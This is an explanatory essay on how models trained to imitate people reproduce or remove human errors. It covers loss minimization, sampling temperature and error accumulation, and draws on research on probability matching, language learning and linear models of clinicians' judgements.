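# Do models trained on human behaviour copy people's mistakes? Error rates, intentions and the limits of imitation

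## How a model trained to copy people treats their mistakes

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of others doing it. Large language models start out this way, by predicting text that people wrote. Records of what people do include their mistakes, so a system trained on them may copy those too. How often it does so depends on the kind of mistake and on how the system picks its answers after training.

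Surveys since 1988 have asked American adults whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun goes around the Earth. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) reports that between 71% and 76% answered correctly over the years, and 72% did in 2018, with "don't know" counted as wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that 70% answer correctly, the other 30% all say the Sun goes around the Earth, and a model is trained only on a large number of these answers. How will the model answer the same question?

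If people get a question wrong three times in ten, training alone produces a model that gets it wrong just as often. Most of its data give the right answer, but getting the model to do so every time takes an extra step after training. On some questions, that step makes its answers worse.

### Why copying reproduces frequencies

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the aim of imitation learning as approximating an expert's policy, meaning how likely the expert is to take each action in each situation. It adds that the learner is not generally supposed to do better than the expert, and that a flawed expert can pass on flaws. Whoever supplies the behaviour may be wrong, as when a survey respondent gives a wrong answer about the Sun, so "demonstrator" is a better term here than "expert". The "imitator" is the model that learns to predict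 the demonstrator's behaviour with no signal about whether it was right.

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every point gives a probability to each possible next token. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that the standard way of training such a model is equivalent to behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the human author is the demonstrator.

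Training lowers a number called the cross-entropy loss. Each recorded answer contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer, and the loss is the average over all the records. Suppose the model gives probability q to "the Earth goes around the Sun". Then 70% of the records contribute −ln q and 30% contribute −ln(1 − q), so the loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

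The slope is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. A model that put 99% on the right answer would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because each respondent who answered wrongly would contribute 4.6. Putting 100% on the right answer would make the loss infinite, because the loss measures how well the model predicts people's answers, not whether those answers are correct.

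The result holds for any number of options. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) write the loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. This is Gibbs' inequality, and *TokenPB* (2026) gives a short proof of it. The constant reflects the variation in people's answers, which training cannot remove.

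Xie and colleagues also have some practical evidence that cross-entropy training makes probabilities track frequencies. They used this loss to further train Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reinforcement learning had left overconfident. Across seven benchmarks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034. But the training labels were meant to be correct, so the experiment provides evidence about frequency matching in general and little evidence about copied mistakes.

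The frequencies a model learns depend on context. If the survey records had included each respondent's occupation, the model would have learned one frequency for physicists and another for everyone else, and it would have reproduced the physicists' frequency when a prompt mentioned a physics degree. So "the human error rate" means the error rate of the people who would plausibly have written what comes next.

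### Estimating a distribution and giving the right answer

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish two tasks for language models that researchers often treat as one. In distribution estimation, the model should output probabilities that match the source of the data. In response prediction, it should give the single answer that is most likely to be right. For a coin that favours heads, distribution estimation means giving the coin's actual probability of heads, while response prediction means answering heads every time.

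Their sharper example is whether the Earth is flat. Suppose that 80% of people say it is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that drew its answers from this distribution would argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. It would reflect public opinion accurately, but people couldn't rely on it for facts.

A standard way to turn an estimator into a predictor is to take the modal answer, the one with the highest probability. Textbooks call the result the Bayes optimal classifier and prove that it has the lowest possible error rate, where an error means a disagreement with the data. When the data are people's answers, the modal answer matches the majority, so it is reliably wrong where most people are wrong.

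A model that copies how often people use words can also make mistakes that the writers didn't, because what people write differs from what they believe. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow.

The phrasing of the prompt also matters. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to its share in ordinary text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get nearly all the probability, because people answering that question would say "are". An imitator can therefore look like a predictor when the prompt resembles situations in which the people it copies were trying to be right.

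The kind of training also matters. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it is mostly an estimator. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's illustration, a human driver's record shows only a right turn at the crossroads, while a teacher network can assign 80% to right and 20% to left. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that a model of human ratings scores highly, which moves it away from the frequencies and towards response prediction.

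### Random errors, shared errors and the imitator's own

The benefit of taking the most common answer depends on how the mistakes are spread over the wrong answers. A random error varies between demonstrators or from one occasion to the next, like a slip in long division that gives one person 412 and another 386. Voting tends to remove such errors. Wagner and Abend note that if mistakes behave like white noise and each judge is right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

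A shared error is one that many people make in the same way. The best-known example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball, which is 5 cents. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) gave the puzzle to a sample of 2,272 German-speaking volunteers. Of these, 28.3% got it right, 68.1% said 10 cents, and 2.3% gave another wrong answer. Polling more people like them would make 10 cents even more likely to be the most common answer.

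The imitator's own errors are mistakes that the demonstrators would not make, and they occur because the model failed to learn or compute something. They can make the other two kinds harder to identify. A model that gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong may have copied a common human mistake or may be bad at subtraction. The answer "10 cents" suggests copying only because bad subtraction would more often give a different answer.

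### Temperature

Most language models draw each token at random from their probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, reshapes those probabilities first. If option i has probability p_i, its new probability is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches 0, the most probable option takes everything, and doing that at each token is greedy decoding. The table applies the formula to three imaginary questions, on the assumption that the model has learned the human frequencies exactly.

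| How people answer | Wrong at T = 1 | Wrong at T = 0.5 | Wrong at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% share one wrong answer | 30% | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| 40% right, 60% share one wrong answer | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 40% right, six different wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 27% | 0.6% |

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T, which explains the pattern. In the first row, odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the truth become 49 to 9 and then about 69 to 1 as T falls. In the second, the odds in favour of the truth start at 2 to 3 and get worse. In the third, 40% of people are again correct, but the right answer is four times as common as each wrong one, so accuracy rises to 73% and then 99%. So a model trained on people who are usually wrong can be right almost all the time, provided that they are wrong in different ways.

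A perfect imitator of Stieger and Reips's volunteers would get the bat-and-ball question right less often as the temperature fell, from 28% of the time at T = 1 to 15% at T = 0.5 and about 1% at T = 0.2. On another trick question in the same test, about machines making widgets, 55.0% of the volunteers were right and 33.1% gave the tempting wrong answer, so a lower temperature would help. No single setting is safe for both questions, and someone who did not already know the answers could not tell from the percentages which question's most common answer was right.

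At T = 1, no improvement is possible in any row, and an imitator sampling at this temperature provably cannot score higher than its best demonstrator.

The arithmetic treats an answer as a single choice, but models apply temperature token by token. Applying it to whole texts would mean summing over every text the model could produce, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes this as intractable. The difference can affect which answer the model favours. If people start the right answer with any of five different words but always start the wrong one with the same word, the most probable first word may belong to the wrong answer even when the right answer is more common.

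Some companies no longer let users change the temperature. An error message in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1, and a software vendor's forum post, *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, quotes Anthropic describing a similar restriction for Claude Sonnet 5. A temperature of 1 does not restore human frequencies in models trained with reinforcement learning. As Xie and colleagues explain, that training itself concentrates probability on high-reward answers. This is an example of sharpening, which means any change that moves probability towards answers a model was already likely to give.

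### Mistakes over many steps

A long task has more chances to go wrong than a one-word answer. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to 50%. The limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. The paper states that this calculation assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no correction of mistakes.

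A model's errors are not always independent, because one can make the next more likely. During training the model sees only contexts that people wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output. An odd token makes the context less familiar, which raises the chance of another odd token. Arora and colleagues use a bound from imitation learning: if the average error per step is ε on human contexts, the total over n steps lies between nε and n²ε. In a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, they found that the total grew close to quadratically. Greedy decoding removes the random errors a model copies from people, but it can add to the model's own. On their measure, it produced 61% more error than a model without accumulation would have, compared with 39% more for sampling at temperature 1.

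Larger models still have this problem. Cao and colleagues tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that their next-token probabilities spread out increasingly as a text went on, while human text showed no such drift. The problem shrank with scale, but only slowly for encyclopaedia articles and stories. At one of the fitted rates, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. It shrank faster for code.

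Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total, one word per turn. They altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100, and bigger models were no less affected. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue text will continue an error-filled record with more errors, which is what accurate imitation of a careless person would produce. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

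Steps are also not independent when a later one corrects an earlier one, which helps the imitator. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly, inserted a false step into its written reasoning, and made it carry on from there. Only 27.8% of 21,238 continuations ended in a wrong answer. In the rest, the model either ignored the false step or corrected it. The rate was 3.9% for grade-school arithmetic and 40.9% for a set of hard reasoning problems, so the model recovered least often on the kind of problem it was worst at. *FoE* (2026) describes how a model can reuse wrong results in its reasoning to produce more wrong results, and correcting the later ones achieves little while the first remains.

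Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the 37% calculation on other grounds. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are real decision points and that the rest follow almost automatically. This makes little difference for a short text. If errors can occur at only nine tokens in a hundred, and the expected number of errors is still one, the chance of an error-free text is 35% instead of 37%. The difference becomes substantial only in longer texts, and only if the number of decision points grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

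### What behaviour leaves out

So far mistakes have been easy to recognise because the questions had known answers, but most human behaviour can't be checked that way. Suppose that the driver at the crossroads turns right on four working days out of five and left on the fifth. She may always mean to go right and sometimes miss the turn, or she may turn left on Fridays to collect her daughter from school. If the record does not show the day of the week, both explanations predict the same data.

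An imitator at temperature 1 turns left one time in five in both stories. The difference between the stories matters when someone wants to remove the mistakes. Lowering the temperature removes the left turns, which is an improvement in the first story but leaves a child waiting in the second. Rarity is a poor guide to what counts as a mistake, because the correct answer can be the rare one, as it was in the bat-and-ball puzzle, which only 28% solved.

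One response is to model the goal behind the behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (a numerical description of what the demonstrator wants) that would explain the actions. But the method needs an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. The driver's left turns are evidence of an errand if she never makes mistakes, but noise if she often does. We cannot tell from her turns alone which assumption is right, and a formal result on inferring intentions shows that this problem is general.

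## People who copy frequencies: guessing games and inconsistent grammar

The driver's left turns were ambiguous because nobody knew where she wanted to go. Psychologists remove most of that doubt with a task in which a player repeatedly guesses which of two things will happen next and earns money for each correct guess. The player soon notices that one outcome happens more often. Guessing that outcome every time, called maximizing, earns the most. Many adults instead guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, which is called probability matching. This looks a lot like what an imitator does at temperature 1, except that these people are trying to be right.

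### The guessing game

Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, gave 84 young adults a typical guessing game. On each of 300 trials, the player pressed a key to predict whether a black ball would appear in the left or the right square, and then saw where it appeared. The ball had a 70% chance of appearing on the left for half of the players and on the right for the other half. Each trial was independent, so the order of past positions could not help players predict the next one. A correct guess earned a point or five cents. Nobody told the players how the computer placed the ball.

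Suppose a player picks the frequent side a share c of the time. The expected share of correct guesses is

0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c.

Maximizing means c = 1 and wins 70% of trials. Matching means c = 0.7 and wins 58%, which is closer to coin-flipping (50%) than to the best possible score. If the frequent outcome has probability p, matching lowers the win rate by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with maximizing. This gap is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points, or one guess in eight. That limit may help to explain why people don't notice they are doing badly.

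Over the last 100 trials, the 84 players chose the frequent side 77% of the time on average. By the formula, choosing it that often wins about 61% of trials. Researchers usually describe such results as approximate matching, although 77% is noticeably higher than the 70% that exact matching would give.

### Averages and individuals

A group average near 70% does not show that any player matches the frequencies. If 40% of players always chose the frequent side and the other 60% pressed keys at random, the average would still be exactly 70%.

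*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) therefore classified each player individually. Adults predicted which of two or three shapes would give a reward. The best shape did so on 70% of trials, and the other shape or shapes accounted for the remaining 30%. The table shows how many players used each strategy in their last 60 guesses.

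| Game | Players | Maximizing | Between matching and maximizing | Matching, random or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| Three shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 |

With two shapes, fewer than half of the players matched, and with three shapes hardly anyone did, even though the definition of matching was broad. Because chance can strongly affect the results of 60 guesses, anyone who chose the best shape between roughly 57% and 81% of the time could count as a matcher.

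Individual people also match frequencies, so matching is not just an artefact of averaging. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) told or showed students that 40 draws from a bag of marbles had produced 30 green and 10 red, then paid them 50 cents for each correct guess about 20 further draws. The students got no feedback between guesses. Koehler and James compared each student's guesses with that student's own estimate of the proportion of green marbles in the bag. Of 102 students, 46 guessed green in exactly the proportion they had estimated, and only 14 guessed green every time.

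A form of matching also appears in perception. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) had people watch a brief flash, hear a burst of noise, and point to where each came from. The best estimate of the sound's position depends on whether the flash and the noise had the same source. Suppose the evidence makes separate sources 70% likely. An observer could always treat the sources as separate, could blend the two estimates 70 to 30, or could treat the sources as separate on 70% of such occasions and as one source on the rest. The third strategy best fit the data for 82 of 110 people. That count excludes 36 others whose data did not clearly favour any strategy, and with everyone included the share was 64%. The study compared only these three strategies, so a fourth might fit better. Still, the result suggests that people can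 match a probability they have inferred themselves, without having seen any frequencies to copy.

### Practice, payment and feedback

Players may match because they have too little reason to do better. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) ran three experiments with large payments, regular feedback and long training. In each, a large proportion of players ended up maximizing, and the payments, feedback and training all contributed. They took this as support for rational choice theory, which predicts that people will eventually settle on whatever pays best.

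Koehler and James describe the same experiments less favourably. Although the players could compare their earnings with those of an optimal strategy, it took many hundreds of trials before most of them were maximizing, which meant pressing the same key every time.

Practice alone does not seem to stop people copying frequencies. When Saldana and colleagues doubled the number of trials, the mix of strategies hardly changed, and players showed no clear improvement over the second half. Small payments make little difference either. In another version of the game, players who guessed wrongly could still collect the full reward by clicking on the correct shape afterwards. Every strategy then earned the same amount, and people played as they had before. Larger sums may still matter, since the study tested only small ones.

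### Looking for patterns

A second explanation is that players don't believe the sequence is random. Anyone who found a real pattern would guess every outcome correctly, and so would guess each one exactly as often as it occurred. On this view, players match frequencies because they are searching for a pattern that isn't there. The economist Nir Vulkan's 2000 literature review was among the works that made this connection.

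Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found some support for it. People who matched when there was no pattern were more likely to find one when there was. But some matchers in the same experiments were not searching for anything. They repeated a guess after a win and switched after a loss. With two options, this means guessing the previous outcome, so the guesses have the same frequencies as the outcomes. In one of the two experiments, these people tended to have less working memory.

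Whether searching for patterns is sensible depends on how common they are. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) considers a game in which one outcome occurs two-thirds of the time. Maximizing wins 67% of trials whether or not there is a pattern. Finding a pattern wins 100%, and matching on a random sequence wins 56%. Compared with maximizing, a successful search therefore gains a third of the trials, while a futile one loses a ninth. If a search always finds any pattern that exists, searching wins more on average than maximizing when the chance of a pattern is above one in four.

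Feher da Silva and Baldo also simulated the evolution of small neural networks, selecting across 1,000 generations for those that best predicted a repeating string of digits. Some networks learned their string. When tested on the same digits in random order, they matched, predicting each digit about as often as it appeared, and scored close to 56%. Networks whose strings were too long to learn always predicted the more common digit and scored about 67% on the random sequence. The more capable networks therefore did worse on that sequence, which shows that matching can arise as a by-product of learning patterns. This is weak evidence about people, because each network could predict only one pattern and could not detect that a sequence was random.

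Koehler and James devised a direct test. Half of their players saw the 40 marbles one at a time, and half learned only the totals. Half of each group then guessed the 20 new draws one by one, and the rest stated only how many times they would guess green. A player who has seen only totals has no sequence to search, and one who states only a total cannot use a pattern. If people match because they are looking for patterns, matching should have been rarer in those conditions, but it wasn't. In a replication with 123 psychology students and imaginary payments, strict matching was most common among the players who both learned and gave only totals. In that group 24 players did it, compared with 3, 14 and 5 in the other three groups.

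Earlier experiments suggested that people maximize more when a second task distracts them, presumably because they stop looking for patterns. FORRT's *Searching for Patterns in Random Sequences*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a preregistered attempt from 2019 that found no reliable effect.

Saldana and colleagues still favour pattern search, mainly because of the three-shape game. With three shapes there are more possible patterns and more to remember, so people may give up sooner and maximize. But their experiments don't rule out that players exaggerate the frequencies by a fixed amount, which would also look more like maximizing when the remaining 30% is split between two options. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 turns 70–30 into 84–16, but it turns 70–15–15 into 92–4–4. People might do something similar in both games without looking for patterns in either.

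The 2017 analysis by Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause matters. They fitted a reinforcement learning model, which keeps a running value for each option and updates it after every outcome. The model keeps separate values for each recent history, such as "left, then right", so it can learn patterns. It can also forget, and it can give extra weight to recent outcomes. It chooses the frequent side with probability

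1 / (1 + e^(−θ(E₁ − E₀))),

where E₁ and E₀ are the current values of the frequent and the rare side. A large θ means that the better option nearly always wins, and θ = 0 means guessing at random, so θ works like the inverse of a temperature.

According to the fitted model, 85% of players searched for patterns, and nearly all of these looked back only one or two trials. Searching did little damage: the model predicted that players would choose the frequent side 76% of the time late in the game, compared with 82% for simulated players who did not search. The figure was 89% for simulated players who did not favour recent outcomes and 94% for those who did not "explore".

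The term "exploration" overstates what the model measures. The players saw where the ball landed whichever side they had guessed, so they learned nothing extra by trying the rare side. The model includes some randomness in people's choices, which could come from curiosity, boredom or a slip of the finger. The percentages also come from simulations that switch off one part of the model at a time, and nobody has done the equivalent in people. They are good evidence that pattern search doesn't fully explain the players' choices, but weaker evidence about the other causes.

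### Intuition and deliberation

Koehler and James think most matching is a simple mistake. Someone who knows that three-quarters of the marbles are green will expect about 15 green ones in the next 20 draws. That expectation comes to mind easily, and people use it to decide how many times to guess green, which is a different question. Maximizing takes more thought because it means planning to be wrong about every red marble.

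After the game, the players ranked descriptions of several strategies by how much each would earn. Fifty of the 102 ranked maximizing above matching, though only 14 had maximized. Of the 46 strict matchers, 18 now preferred maximizing, while only one maximizer now preferred matching. Koehler and James also found that matchers scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains the bat-and-ball puzzle. In both the game and the puzzle, an answer comes quickly to mind and a little checking would show that it is wrong. But 28 of the strict matchers still did not prefer maximizing after comparing the two strategies, so their mistake was not just a failure to think of maximizing.

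Other evidence supports this. *Maximizing as satisficing* (Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, 2020) lists studies in which people matched less if they had high cognitive ability, were told about the possible strategies beforehand, or played in small groups.

Feher da Silva and colleagues object that most of the evidence for this account comes from games without feedback, in which the players know how the outcomes arise. In the usual game, players learn from hundreds of wins and losses, and habits formed that way may have little to do with a first intuition. The three-shape game also fits the account poorly, because most people maximized even though expecting 70% from one shape is just as easy with two other shapes as with one.

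Saldana and colleagues gave the game to Guinea baboons on touch screens, with a pellet of wheat for each correct choice. By the midpoint the baboons were choosing the best shape more than 95% of the time, whether there were two shapes or three. If maximizing takes careful deliberation in humans, it is odd that baboons learn it so easily. But when a wrong choice led to a second try and the same pellet, only 2 of 13 baboons kept maximizing, and most of the others kept touching the same place on the screen whatever shape was there. Comparisons with more distant species are weak evidence because the findings conflict. Saldana and colleagues cite studies in which fish and pigeons match, whereas Feher da Silva and Baldo cite others in which they maximize.

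Maximizing does not always reflect understanding in humans either. Schulze and colleagues had 81 people play alone and another 81 play in groups of three. The game had 576 trials, and in half of them the outcomes repeated a fixed pattern of 12. On the random half, groups did as well as the best individuals. On the patterned half, they did no better than the average individual. Recordings of their discussions suggest this was because groups that missed the pattern had often accepted maximizing as good enough and stopped looking. As with the driver, the record of choices is the same whether a player who always presses the same key has realised that the sequence is random or has decided that finding the pattern is too much work.

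No single explanation fits all of these results. Most likely, several kinds of player produce similar percentages. Some follow an easy intuition, some look for patterns, some copy the last outcome, and some are just inconsistent. The proportion of each kind depends on the game.

### Learning from inconsistent grammar

Children who learn a language from people who speak or sign it imperfectly are in a position much closer to an imitator's. They learn from examples that contain errors, and nobody pays them for correct answers.

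The best-known case is a deaf boy called Simon in Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport's *When learners surpass their models* (2004). His parents were also deaf but had started to learn American Sign Language only in their teens, and like many late learners they used its grammar inconsistently. Simon learned the language from them alone. Its verbs of motion have parts that show, among other things, the path of the movement and the kind of object moving. When tested at seven, Simon formed the movement parts correctly nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for his parents. He did about as well on these as deaf children whose parents had signed from birth, but he did worse than those children on the handshapes that stand for the moving object, which his parents used even less consistently.

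We would expect this from a learner who picks up the most common form and uses it nearly every time. But Simon is one child, and no experimenter controlled his parents' errors.

Carla Hudson Kam and Newport therefore invented small languages and taught them to volunteers. In their 2005 experiments, a short word like "the" accompanied nouns only some of the time, and nothing in the sentence predicted when. Adults who had heard it with 45%, 60% or 75% of nouns used it at roughly those rates themselves. Children of about six tended to follow a rule instead, with some always using the word and others always leaving it out. Children can therefore make a language more regular without making it more correct. For example, a child who never uses a word that adults use 60% of the time is consistently doing what adults do less often.

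Adults regularize too when the variation is complicated enough. In experiments that Hudson Kam and Newport published in 2009, one form appeared 60% of the time and others shared the remaining 40%. Adults reproduced this mixture when there were only a few other forms, but when there were sixteen, each of them rare, they used the main form almost all the time. They were able to learn rare forms, and learned all of them when each had its own consistent context. The result resembles the three-shape game and the arithmetic of temperature, in which the most likely answer gains most when there are many alternatives and each is unlikely.

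Adults can also make inconsistent grammar predictable while keeping its variety. Saldana and colleagues cite experiments in which adults who met random variation began to tie each variant to a context, for example by using one form with some words and another with the rest. Children were less likely to do this.

People may rely on the same habits when they learn grammar and when they play guessing games. *Rational After All*, which compares humans and monkeys over long runs of trials, reports that adults exaggerated high frequencies to a similar degree whether or not the task involved language. This suggests that language learners don't need a special mechanism to regularize. However, this evidence comes from adults, and the large differences in Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments were between adults and children.

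### What a model trained on the players would do

A person who matches and a model that reproduces its data can produce the same percentages for different reasons. The player has seen which guesses win but follows a rule that wins less often than always guessing the more frequent outcome. The model has never received a payoff, and it gives the frequent outcome 70% only because that is the outcome's share of the training data. Better feedback or a description of maximizing may change the player's guesses. Changing the temperature is enough to change how often the model produces each outcome.

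The 2017 data allow a rough estimate of how a model trained to predict the players' guesses would perform. The players chose the frequent side 77% of the time, and 65% of their guesses matched the previous outcome. Together, these figures imply that they chose the frequent side about 80% of the time when it had just come up and about 70% of the time when the other side had. An imitator that predicted each guess from the last outcome alone and sampled at temperature 1 would copy both tendencies and win about 61% of trials, as the players did. If it always gave the most probable guess, it would pick the frequent side every time and win 70%. It would then beat the average player by nine percentage points without learning anything about the payoffs, and do exactly as well as a player who already maximized.

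When people guess one trial at a time, taking the most common guess removes the errors that matching causes, because those errors fall on different trials. This can fail when people state a whole plan at once, because most of them may make the same error. In Koehler and James's replication, about 30 players gave only the total number of guesses for each colour, and 24 of them matched strictly. For a bag that is three-quarters green, this means planning 15 green guesses out of 20. A model that learned from these answers and gave the most probable one would always match, whereas at temperature 1 it would at least sometimes give a better plan.

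### Language models as players

A language model can also play the game, using a prompt that contains the earlier outcomes, the reward and a request for the next guess. If the model names the frequent outcome 70% of the time, the reason is unclear. It may be continuing the list as text, in which case 70% is an accurate forecast. It may be predicting what a human player would write, or it may be trying to win but playing badly. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, the right behaviour depends on whether the task is to give a forecast or the best guess.

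The order of the options can also distort the results, as the baboons' habit of touching one place did. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that the models of the time favoured particular answer letters, such as A, regardless of the answers beside them. A model with that habit would look like a perfect maximizer if A were the frequent outcome and like a hopeless player if B were. Experimenters can control for this by swapping the options in half of the runs, as Feher da Silva and colleagues did with left and right.

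Models of that generation did poorly on a separate test, in which they were asked to produce outcomes with a stated probability. Jia Gu and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024), found that models could understand a probability distribution but struggled to produce samples from it. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked models for sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias the researchers tested for, and more strongly than people do, while the older GPT-3.5 came closer to real randomness. People are bad at inventing random sequences, so the models may have copied a human mistake and exaggerated it.

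When a model generates many coin flips in one long answer, it can use the earlier flips to adjust the balance as it goes. If a thousand users each ask for a single flip, there are no earlier flips to use, and the share of heads depends only on the probability the model gives to the word "heads" and on the temperature. At temperature 1, a model that gives "heads" a probability of 95% will output it for about 950 of those users, even if it can explain what a fair coin is. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by calling a random number generator.

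## Statistical models of clinicians and pilots that did better than the originals

An imitator of the guessing-game players could beat them by always giving their most common guess. Decades earlier, psychologists had found something similar in much harder decisions, such as diagnosing mental illness. They fitted a weighted sum of test scores to an expert's past judgments, without using any information about which were right, and the weighted sum was often more accurate than the expert. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping.

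### Goldberg's psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnosis was clearly either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire scored on a set of scales. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the 11 weights, one per scale, that best reproduced their ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in this step.

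The table shows how strongly the ratings and the models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Psychologists | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The gains were small but consistent. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied, and none of the other four was worse by more than about 0.01. The models also worked on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

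Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or bored psychologist may rate a profile differently from the day before, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same profile the same rating. The fitting method also matters. Linear regression minimizes the squared difference between prediction and rating, so its best prediction of a varying rating is the average. The model therefore leaves out much of the random error without any change in sampling temperature. It helps that the model has only 11 weights, because a model flexible enough to memorize all 861 ratings would have reproduced their random errors as well.

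### The lens-model equation

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed, treats a judgment and the true outcome as two functions of the same cues, such as test scores. It leads to an equation for the judge's accuracy, r_a, which is the correlation between judgments and outcomes:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.

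If C is zero, accuracy is G × R_e × R_s. Replacing the judge with the model makes R_s equal to 1, because a weighted sum predicts the model's output perfectly. For example, if G = 0.8, R_e = 0.6 and R_s = 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.34 and the model's is 0.48.

The model keeps the judge's G, so it reproduces any mistakes the judge makes about what the cues mean. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. If G were −0.8 in the example, the judge's accuracy would be −0.34 and the model's −0.48, so the model would be wrong more reliably than the judge. Lowering the temperature likewise makes wrong answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle more consistent.

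C is the correlation between the part of the judgments that a weighted sum of the cues can't predict and the corresponding part of the outcomes. It is positive if the judge notices something useful that the model lacks, such as an informative combination of two scores or a cue that nobody recorded. A perfectly consistent psychologist who relied on combinations of scores would still have an R_s below 1, so R_s doesn't measure consistency alone. The model would discard the psychologist's knowledge of those combinations along with any noise. In the example, the judge would beat the model only if C were above about 0.25.

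Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R_e, 0.77 for R_s and 0.08 for C. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, the first term is 0.24 and the second is between 0.04 and 0.05. Removing the inconsistency raised accuracy by 0.07, but losing the psychologist's extra knowledge cancelled more than half of that gain.

Judging by the same figures, an imitator sampling at temperature 1 would have been less accurate than the psychologist. If it had added just enough random variation to each prediction to be as unpredictable as the psychologist, its accuracy would have been about 0.24, compared with the psychologist's 0.28. This is because some of the psychologist's apparent noise was knowledge, which random variation would not reproduce.

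A linear model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct rule is more complicated than a weighted sum. Goldberg describes a 1961 study in which Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson taught people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The correct answer depended on how the features combined. After long practice, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, and a linear model of those answers correlated 0.89.

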